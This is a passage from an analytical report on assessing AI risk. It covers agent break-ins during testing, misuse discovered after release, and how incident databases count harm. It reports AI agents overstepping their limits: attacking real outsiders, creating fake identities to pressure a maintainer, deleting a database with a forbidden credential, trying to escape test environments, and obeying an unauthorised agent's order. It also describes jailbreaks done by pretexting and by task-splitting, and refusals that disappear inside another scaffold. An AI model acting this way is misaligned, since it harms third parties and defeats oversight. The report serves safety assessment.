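The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

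In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. This activity lasted from July 25 to July 28, when AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it.

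AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's test environments were open to the internet by mistake. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to complete within its limits. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed, so this mistake is only part of the explanation. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

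Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI then replayed the worst case in a simulation that could not affect anyone. They added up to 16 clues that the volunteer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked every time. When they also added an explicit order not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers' most useful finding for test designers is that a model's answers are a poor guide to its actions. When asked separately whether an attack would harm a real person, Mythos 5 often answered correctly, yet it attacked when it returned to the same task. Six of the seven models in this experiment showed this gap between answers and actions. Its size depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the volunteer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. Even so, an operator learns little about how a model will act by asking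 it about its rules.

In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The figures were 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, two of the newer Anthropic models. The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the apparent improvement would carry over to real use. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

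### From these tests to ordinary use

The rate of nine bad runs out of 43 shouldn't be applied to the public, because most people don't ask an AI system to hack anything, and few give an agent days of computing to spend on a task it can't complete. AISI had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that a company spokesperson made the same point after a related break-in during an outside contractor's tests of OpenAI's models, stressing "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use".

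Ordinary operators can create some of these conditions by accident, which is the stronger reason for concern. PocketOS's agent was doing routine commercial work when it hit an obstacle, found a credential it was not meant to use, and deleted a database. Missing files, expired passwords and contradictory rules are common in any office, and each can make a task impossible to do properly. AISI (2026) gives the same reason for studying the incident, noting that people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks without supervision.

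The protections are also less certain outside a developer's own products. An operator that builds an agent on someone else's model writes its own instructions and may not monitor the agent's reasoning. Even where safeguards do reduce harmful behaviour a hundredfold, heavy use can still leave many cases. If an agent without safeguards took a harmful shortcut in one of every 1,000 difficult tasks, safeguards would lower the rate to one in 100,000. At 10 million such tasks a day, that would still be 100 harmful shortcuts daily. These rates are invented, and the incidents show only that the behaviour is possible, not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

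Operators can look for unexpected behaviour themselves by giving the agent tasks with no legitimate solution in a disposable copy of the system. For example, they can ask it to update a record it has no permission to change and see whether it stops and reports the problem. The tasks should be long and resemble the operator's own work. Someone also has to review the agent's actions, because a final report that the task is complete looks the same whether or not the agent cheated.

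### Agents in groups

The Hugging Face incident is the most detailed evidence so far of what many interacting agents can do. The agents divided up the work, with some looking for weaknesses and others for credentials. They also adopted one another's goals. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system was unauthorised and paused. It carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, although that agent had no authority to give the instruction.

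Some agents in the group refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Others got in the way of agents doing similar work and ignored requests to pause. In AISI's much smaller tests, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

Both incidents happened in tests, but neither was a controlled experiment that compared the same agents on the same tasks with and without a way to communicate. It is therefore hard to say how much of the damage came from cooperation and how much 700 agents working separately would have done anyway. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and it believes the habit grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much the communication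 added to the damage.

There is even less evidence from the field. OpenAI's products already include agents that work together on a shared task through an approved channel, so groups of agents are in ordinary use. But neither incident involved a group in public use harming people. The hypothetical loop between the bank and the benefits agency involves a different danger, because those agents react to each other's actions without ever exchanging messages or sharing a goal.

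The 3/n bound doesn't cover failures that arise from interactions between agents if the tests involve one agent at a time. A thousand agents can form almost 500,000 pairs, as well as larger groups, and 100,000 clean tests of a single agent include none of these. An operator that plans to run agents together has to test them together, with at least one agent that passes on false information or gives orders it isn't authorised to give.

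## Anticipating harmful uses discovered after release

An assessor anticipating misuse has to consider who might want to do harm with a system, what means they already have, and what the system would add. Developers think about these questions before release, but users keep finding uses that no developer had foreseen.

### How people find new uses

Suppose 50 testers each spend 40 hours a week for six weeks looking for harmful uses of a model, a total of 12,000 hours. If a billion people then use the model for one minute each, they spend almost 17 million hours with it. Some of them have motives, skills or data that none of the testers had.

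People usually find a new use by adding something to the model, such as a tool, more time or private data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of connecting a model to robotic equipment that makes chemicals. A model that fails at a task after ten minutes may succeed if someone lets it work all night. A leaked file on 200,000 benefit claimants is too long for a small gang of fraudsters to read, but a model can read all of it. An operator can also build a model into a product that gives millions of people access to an ability the model already had, as X did with Grok's image editing.

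None of these gains requires a change to the model, so they remain possible even when its capability is fixed. How much they matter depends on how much the model can do that nobody has yet got it to do.

### How much ability lies unused at release

Davidson and colleagues tried to measure what such additions had achieved by 2023. Each addition improved scores on different tests, so the researchers converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C performs as well, once it has the addition, as a plain model trained with a larger amount C′. Then:

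compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, researchers trained Toolformer, a small language model, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20. Most of the additions in the survey had gains above 5. Any extra training typically took less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, but some additions made the model use 100 times as much computing to run.

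Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. They warned that a gain of 5 on one test is less useful than five times the training, because some additions improve only one skill, as a calculator helps only with arithmetic. The figures are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning, web search and other useful additions into their products, so users start with much of the gain that outsiders once had to find.

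Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, offer more recent evidence. With a university's permission, ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in its network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers scored each finding by how difficult and how serious it was. They had also written a scaffold of their own, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among copies of a model, keeps notes over many hours and checks findings before submitting them. Three of the set-ups used the same model, GPT-5:

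| Software around GPT-5 | Score on the real network | Professionals it beat | Success on a standard hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 5 of 10 | 48.6% |
| Codex | 38.6 | 2 of 10 | Not reported |
| CyAgent | 19.4 | None | 45.9% |

A developer who relied on the standard test would have concluded that ARTEMIS added almost nothing, and Lin and colleagues attributed the small difference on that test to chance. On the real network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high as CyAgent. A version that used a mixture of other models did even better, beating nine of the ten professionals.

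The software also affected whether the models refused. Anthropic's Claude Code refused the task, but the model inside it, Claude Sonnet 4, took part without refusing when ARTEMIS gave it the work. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in somebody else's scaffold.

The study covered one network, and the researchers designed both the scaffold and the scoring. ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with graphical interfaces. Even so, in *Import AI 438*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from the study that today's AI systems are "under-elicited", meaning they can do more than people have so far got out of them. He sees the same pattern in science and mathematics.

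Some researchers think this overstates how much ability is left to discover. Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, which brings out much of the ability that users once needed clever prompts to reach. On programming tests, elaborate scaffolds may add fairly little. By one account, Claude Opus 4 solved about 67% of the tasks in a well-known test with only a command line, and about 74% with a fuller set-up. Vast amounts of extra computing might achieve what the next model would do six to 12 months later, but would cost so much that waiting makes more sense. The argument for waiting is weaker under fixed capability, because no better model is coming and people have good reason to keep working on the old one.

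Lin and colleagues' results are consistent with both views. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming exercises and short hacking tests. ARTEMIS added little on those tasks but a lot on a long, untidy job in an unfamiliar network. Unused ability is probably small on tasks that resemble a developer's training and tests, and larger on other tasks. Assessors should therefore be wary of a reassuring score on a standard test.

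A model may also fail to show an ability because it doesn't try. Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to look for mathematical flaws in encryption methods. In one of their prompts, quoted in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Willison, 2026), they complained that models tend to think the problem is impossible "so they don't try". After much urging, the model found flaws in HAWK, a method for digital signatures, and in a weakened version of the AES encryption standard. Neither flaw affects today's computer systems in practice. The computing cost $100,000, according to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026). A safety tester with a smaller budget who accepted the model's first answer would have recorded that it couldn't find such flaws.

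### The ciphers of autumn 2026

*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes a sudden run of codebreaking successes. Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

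Much of what looks like a large store of unused ability probably arrived with new models. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3 and planned to extend it to paying users over the following week (Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The wave of solutions began soon afterwards. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff (2026)) describes months of trying to get leading models to solve an important old cipher. Only Fable 5.1 produced a solution that checked out, after 44 minutes' work in August. The historian Benjamin Breen expects historians who work with current models to make numerous advances, and adds that this was not the case "as recently as last year" (Breen (2026), *AI labs need to start funding historical research*).

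Older models could already solve some ciphers. Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on encrypted historical postcards, most of which have simple ciphers, and the models solved selected examples. Jaff also thinks that other leading models might have solved the same cipher as Fable 5.1, because it depended on one overlooked clue. The key was the text of the book in which the cipher appeared. Giving last year's models the same list, with as much time and encouragement, would show how much of the success was new.

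The ciphers are better evidence of how quickly people find uses for a model once they have it. Astra is a general-purpose model, and Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. Within about six weeks of Astra's release, people using it and rival models had solved most of the ciphers on a specialist's list.

Church's explanation was that AI mostly brings persistence. Historians knew methods that would have worked on such letters, but the letters weren't worth weeks of anyone's time. Many small organisations' computers have been fairly safe for the same reason, but an AI agent that can keep trying makes them worth attacking.

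### Why the same model matters more to some people

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares the threshold for a harmful act to a gate, and the means a person already has to a ladder with rungs such as money, expertise, materials, equipment and access. A model can add rungs, but whether someone reaches the gate depends on how many they already had. The gate's height represents how difficult the act is for that person, not how much harm it would cause.

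In the hypothetical benefits office example, a fraudster needs claimants' personal details, convincing messages and bank accounts to receive the money. A model can write the messages, but that is little help to a teenager who has neither the details nor the accounts. Suppose instead that a gang has both, and employs ten people who can each write to 50 claimants a day. With the model, the gang could go from contacting 500 claimants a day to as many as its bank accounts can handle.

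An assessor should therefore compare what a particular kind of person can do with and without the model, and then identify which obstacles remain. CSIS recommends separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states. A single overall danger score would not show how the risk from the teenager differs from the risk from the gang.

### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit pictures on the site with Grok, without permission from the people who had posted or appeared in them. Many users asked Grok to undress women in ordinary photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

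The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of them were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated, more conservatively, that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

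The figure for children implies about 100 such images in the sample, so with sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. For the larger totals, the main uncertainty is what counts as sexualised. Neither estimate gives the number of real people who appeared in the images without consenting. If half of the 3 million images showed such people, and each person appeared in ten, 150,000 people would have been affected. Both assumptions are guesses, but the true number would have to be far smaller for this not to count as mass harm through loss of rights. It would still not be a catastrophe under California's law.

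The users who asked for these images were misusing Grok, but X's product decisions allowed them to do it on this scale. "Nudify" apps had offered similar edits for years, though people had to look for them. X set a low barrier to misuse (CSIS's "gate") and supplied almost everything users needed (its "ladder"), with the photographs, the editing tool and an audience in one place.

On January 9, X restricted Grok's image generation in posts to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X could have set such limits before launching the feature, because this misuse was easy to foresee. A tester could have found the problem just by uploading a photograph and making the kind of request that nudify apps already advertised.

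### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation.

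The group persuaded Claude to help by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Such deception is hard to block because real security firms make the same requests. Lin and colleagues, for example, did this kind of testing in their study. The group used a model that was already available, and connected it to mostly ordinary security software with its own scaffold.

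A novice with Claude couldn't have done 80–90% of what this group did. The group already had targets, infrastructure and people who could judge what was worth stealing, and Claude mainly saved it labour. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down, such as reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a secret discovery.

Saving labour can still greatly increase the harm. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations, provided staff time was the limiting factor. Anthropic noticed this campaign in mid-September, and over the next ten days it investigated, banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

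### The attacks of autumn 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter predicting that attackers would use AI for more frequent and more complicated attacks in the months ahead. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* reports that the signatories urged businesses and governments to fix existing weaknesses in their software.

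The number of AI-assisted attacks rose, as predicted. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or using illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

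In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 reports a day, up from fewer than seven. AI may have played a part in many of these breaches, but the count isn't limited to breaches involving AI and doesn't show how many people were affected. One flaw in a popular product could produce hundreds of reports, and a report may arrive some time after the breach.

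The British centre's finding is encouraging because defenders don't have to wait for new technology, but less so for organisations that can't afford good practice, such as the hospitals and city halls with no full-time security staff. Suppose 10,000 of a country's 100,000 organisations are badly defended, and attackers without AI try 1% of all organisations each year and break into about 100. If AI lets them try 8%, they will break into about 800, using the same methods on the same weaknesses.

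AI also helps defenders. CSIS notes that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 fixes. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and poorly defended organisations tend to be slow to do so.

It isn't clear how much of the rise came from better models. Astra appeared in the month the rise began, and it was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026). The British centre gives more weight to cheap models and familiar methods. If that is right, attacks could keep increasing for some time even if models stopped improving, as more criminals adopted what others were already doing.

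### Biological misuse

A biological attack could kill far more people than a typical cyberattack, but it requires materials, equipment and practical skill that a model can't supply. The evidence on how much current models help is mixed. CSIS cites a study in which people without expertise who used a leading model as well as the internet had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with those who used the internet alone. Because this figure compares odds rather than success rates, a 10% success rate with the internet alone would correspond to about 34% with the model added.

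Someone with a written protocol still has to carry it out in the laboratory. CSIS also cites a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work, and AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage procedure. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, especially if few people in either group finished. The trial used models from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

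Developers have acted without waiting for a clear answer. In 2025, developers including Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their systems would give novices serious help. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July.

Experts disagree mainly about which step toward harm is missing. CSIS stresses materials and laboratories, and concludes that AI helps most when someone already has them. In its example, researchers used specialised AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 and found 16 that worked. The project required experts, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening.

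*Catastrophic AI misuse*, from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, is more pessimistic. It notes that several leading models outperformed human virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge normally gained through experience. If lack of this knowledge stops most would-be attackers, models may already be removing an important barrier. The laboratory trial is some evidence against that for novices, but it provides little evidence about whether models could help a trained biologist who is stuck on one step.

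80,000 Hours also cites a 2023 survey in which 73% of AI researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The survey asked about future AI and didn't separate how likely respondents thought this was from how bad it would be, so it can't show whether current models pose this risk.

### What open weights change

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall or change the copies people have downloaded, even after learning that someone is misusing them. Davidson and colleagues' survey suggests that the holder of a copy can fine-tune away its safeguards with little computing. Some additions to trained models in the survey took less than 0.01% of the computing used for the original training.

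Unused ability matters more when a developer releases the weights, because a better scaffold discovered a year later can make every existing copy more capable. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers apply protections before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. For an open-weight model, the developer has to allow for later improvements before release, because it cannot recall the weights afterwards.

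Open-weight models are capable enough for harmful uses discovered after release to matter. Schneier's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* describes a test of five leading models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, on 191 codebreaking tasks. Each model broke between 65% and 86% of the encryption schemes that people already knew how to break. The models may have memorized published methods for some of these, but a criminal can exploit a known weakness without a new method.

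Keeping the weights private does not guarantee safety. Grok's image editing ran on a service that X could change at any time, yet it produced millions of sexualised images before the first restriction. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which stops some people from misusing them, although others can rent it.

Open weights also make misuse harder to discover. Anthropic found the espionage campaign by examining activity on its service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer could not have seen the activity, and the 30 organisations would have had to notice the attacks themselves.

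## Reading the incident data

Public counts of AI incidents differ by a factor of about ten. In about May 2026, the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents, while a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed 14,530 incidents and hazards. The totals differ because the two projects find and define cases differently, so readers can infer little from the gap about how dangerous current systems are.

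### How the databases find and define cases

Contributors send reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide which ones describe a distinct incident. The editors accept any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated, so the total includes near misses and unproven claims. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions, and that 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors come across incidents in the news instead of searching for them, so the contents of the database depend heavily on what a hundred or so people happen to read.

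The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to group news articles in many languages, and a language model labels each group an incident, a hazard or irrelevant. An incident has led to harm, directly or indirectly, while a hazard could plausibly do so. The monitor's total of 14,530 consists of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it can count a follow-up story a week later as a second incident.

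The monitor also picks up stories that aren't about any particular event. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) covers a general trend, and the monitor's software labelled it an incident because the attacks are "actively occurring". The OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) covers a report that 32% of organisations had suffered breaches involving APIs. The software labelled that story a hazard because the article described no specific AI incident, so only the first story adds to the count of harm.

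People also curate AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). It covers simple automation and public disputes as well as AI, so it can include cases like Robodebt.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds risk categories and severity ratings to reports from the AI Incident Database and collects no cases of its own. Its 1,498 incidents in June 2026 were therefore largely the same as the database's, and adding the two totals would count nearly all of them twice.

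### Merging the records

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. They first joined records that shared a news article or an AI Incident Database number. A language model then removed OECD entries that reported no actual harm or in which AI played no part. Next, software grouped similarly worded records dated within 45 days of each other, and the model decided which of them described the same event. The researchers counted a continuous episode as one incident, including any lawsuit, fine or recall that followed.

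The researchers told the model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because wrongly merging two incidents would erase one of them, while missing a match would only leave a duplicate. The total therefore probably includes some duplicates. More than two-thirds of the incidents, 6,129, came from the OECD monitor alone, and Mengesha and colleagues found far more duplicates there than in the AI Incident Database.

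Allmendinger and colleagues also found that companies reported only 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The study counted only incidents involving a company with suitable filings from both before and after the event. Companies use these filings to tell investors about risks to their finances, and one misleading picture in Google's search results doesn't threaten the finances of its owner, Alphabet. Companies may also have described incidents elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their agents' break-ins, but the study excluded both companies because they weren't registered with the SEC.

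Even so, the result shows how much the databases depend on outsiders. If journalists, users and lawyers all miss a failure, a company's filings will almost never reveal it. Nobody can calculate what share of all incidents companies report, because unreported incidents are missing from the total.

### More incidents, or more reports

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, takes its main incident count from the AI Incident Database. Reported incidents stayed below 100 a year until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives the index's figure for 2023 as 149, so the count grew by more than half in both 2024 and 2025. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

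Stanford HAI also reports a survey of business leaders outside China, in which 8% of organisations said they had experienced an AI incident. The share was the same in 2024 and 2025, although affected organisations tended to report more incidents each in 2025. OpenAI says its models reach two million businesses. If 8% of those had an incident, that would be 160,000 businesses. The companies surveyed may not be typical, and most of the incidents would surely be minor. But if only one in a hundred belonged in a database, that would still be 1,600, more than four times the number the AI Incident Database recorded in 2025.

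Many cases are missing from incident databases because each has to pass several filters. Mengesha and colleagues describe how someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed, make a record that survives and get it to someone who reports it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. If half the cases that reached each of these six filters passed it, one in 64 would enter the database. If journalists then became interested enough in AI to report every recorded case, the count would double without any change in the harm.

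Duplicates can distort a trend just as badly. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, an almost tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

### Counting without a denominator

Even a perfect count of harm wouldn't show whether systems were becoming more dangerous, because the count also depends on how much people use them. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

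Those totals are too uncertain to quote as counts of harm, because the researchers took their failure rates from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, not from ordinary use. The fall in the rate is more believable than its level, provided the tests exaggerated failures by about the same amount in both years. After roughly allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% chance that exposure was growing while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both were growing. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

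They couldn't classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how many attacks they attempt and failed attacks go unreported. This is a serious gap, because misuse is the largest category in the databases.

### Large faults and hidden ones

Allmendinger and colleagues count a continuous episode as one incident. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, which they count as one incident. Grok's weeks of sexualised images would also be one incident, although Grok produced perhaps 3 million of them. By this count, a year in which 100 chatbots each insulted one person would look 100 times worse than a year in which one benefits agency wrongly cut off 200,000 people.

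One way to address this is to estimate how many instances of harm each entry contains. Mengesha and colleagues did this for the AI Incident Database's 12 matches on self-harm in 2025 and got a total between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of it. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a count of harmful chatbot characters. Neither was a count of people a chatbot had hurt, so estimating size this way introduced a new error.

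Slow harm is the most likely to be missing from incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

Even public activity by AI agents can go unnoticed for months. Fortune (2026) reported in September that outside researchers had found traces of OpenAI's stray agents on a publicly readable chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. The agents had made close to 30 edits there between May and July, leaving links to help one another with tasks.

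### What kinds of harm, and how severe

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give the MIT tracker's breakdown of its 1,498 incidents:

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
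| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

Malicious use makes up a similar share, 43%, of Allmendinger and colleagues' larger collection. Almost half of those cases have no organisation recorded as the AI system's supplier or operator. The breakdown is less useful for configuration errors and unexpected behaviour, because neither has its own domain. A wrong income limit and a misread payslip could both be classified under system failures, or under discrimination if they mainly hurt one group.

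The tracker also rates each incident's severity from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm. Each kind gets separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm the rater infers from the description. Giudici and colleagues measured how unevenly incidents are spread across the ratings from 1 to 5, using a version of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Environmental harm scored highest on this index, followed by harm to infrastructure, property, people's bodies and democracy, and malicious content scored lowest.

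The index measures how concentrated the incidents are in any one of the five ratings. A hundred incidents all rated 1 would score 0.462, and so would a hundred all rated 5. Environmental harm scores 0.461 because almost every incident is rated 1 for it. A 1 seems to mean little or no harm of that kind. For example, a 2015 case that exposed children to malicious content is rated 1 for direct physical harm. The score therefore doesn't show that a few disasters cause most of the environmental harm, and Giudici and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't indicate greater severity.

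On another measure in the paper, which takes the order of the ratings into account, direct ratings lean furthest towards the severe end for malicious content, followed by civil rights, privacy and financial harm. Even for financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5. We can't tell from the ratings whether those ten account for most of the money lost, because a 5 doesn't stand for any particular sum. The tracker has fields for the number of people involved, which would be more direct evidence of whether a few cases cause most of the harm, but this analysis didn't use them.

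The ratings also reduce very large differences in harm to a few points. In 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse burst a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital. That incident is rated 2 for direct physical harm, while an airliner crash the same year is rated 4. The rating doesn't show how many people died in the crash, and anything worse has to share the next rating up.

News reports are also an unreliable guide to how severe an incident was, because reporters often write before anyone knows how it will end. The first accounts of PocketOS's deleted database described a loss that looked permanent, but the hosting company later recovered the data. Allmendinger and colleagues count harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported harm, and some of those lawsuits will fail. The databases can therefore overstate the harm in the cases they contain while missing many others.

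### Tens of thousands of agent incidents

In *Scoop*, a September report for Axios, Mills (2026) wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, contrasted this with the "dozens" that OpenAI had mentioned shortly before. The word "toll" suggests casualties, but most of these incidents had no known victim.

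The tally covers agents that got round safeguards, left closed test environments, hijacked websites or set up message boards. It includes both successful and failed attempts, in tests and in real use. Some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour. Mills gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks it couldn't complete any other way.

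Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If agents did something problematic in 5% of 400,000 runs, there would be 20,000 incidents, possibly without any effect on people outside the company. Under the OECD's definitions, a failed escape attempt would be a hazard at most. The AI Incident Database could accept some of the attempts as near harm if somebody wrote about them and a contributor submitted the article. Few, if any, would meet a legal definition of catastrophe.

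A single investigation can produce very different totals, depending on what is counted. A headline about Anthropic's first review of its tests could accurately report six runs, three organisations broken into, 15 computers that ran a malicious package, or about 9,000 targets scanned by one model.

Marcus is right to ask about the incidents not covered by that "most", which may have done harm. Mills gives no number for them. The tally would be much more useful if the companies published it with the number of runs, the conditions of each test, and how many incidents affected anyone outside the companies. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so their rate can visibly change long before a disaster happens.

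### What four quiet years can rule out

ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Suppose that no AI incident in the four years since then has crossed some high threshold of harm, and that such events happen independently at an average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4r). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−4r) = 0.05, so 4r ≈ 3 and r ≈ 0.75

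Four years without an event are therefore compatible with a rate of up to three events every four years, which would mean a 53% chance of at least one in the next 12 months. The true rate could also be close to zero. At a rate of about one event every six years, there would be an even chance of seeing none in a four-year period.

The bound depends on several assumptions, and most of the realistic changes to them make it looser:

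| Assumption | 95% upper bound, events a year |
|---|---|
| Constant rate, and people notice every event | 0.75 |
| People notice only half of such events | 1.5 |
| The rate doubles each year as use grows | 1.6 in the latest year |
| One event did cross the threshold | 1.2 |

The third row matters most, because far more people use AI now than in 2023, and most of the quiet period came when much less AI was in use. If the rate doubles every year, the first year counts as one unit of exposure and the next three as two, four and eight, for a total of 15. The bound is then 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2 events per unit, which is 1.6 events for the eight units in the latest year.

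It is also doubtful that disasters are independent, because failures with a common cause can cluster, and we learn less from a quiet period between clusters. The assessor also has to choose the threshold before looking at the record, because no past case can cross a threshold set just above the worst one so far.

### Whether any case crosses a threshold

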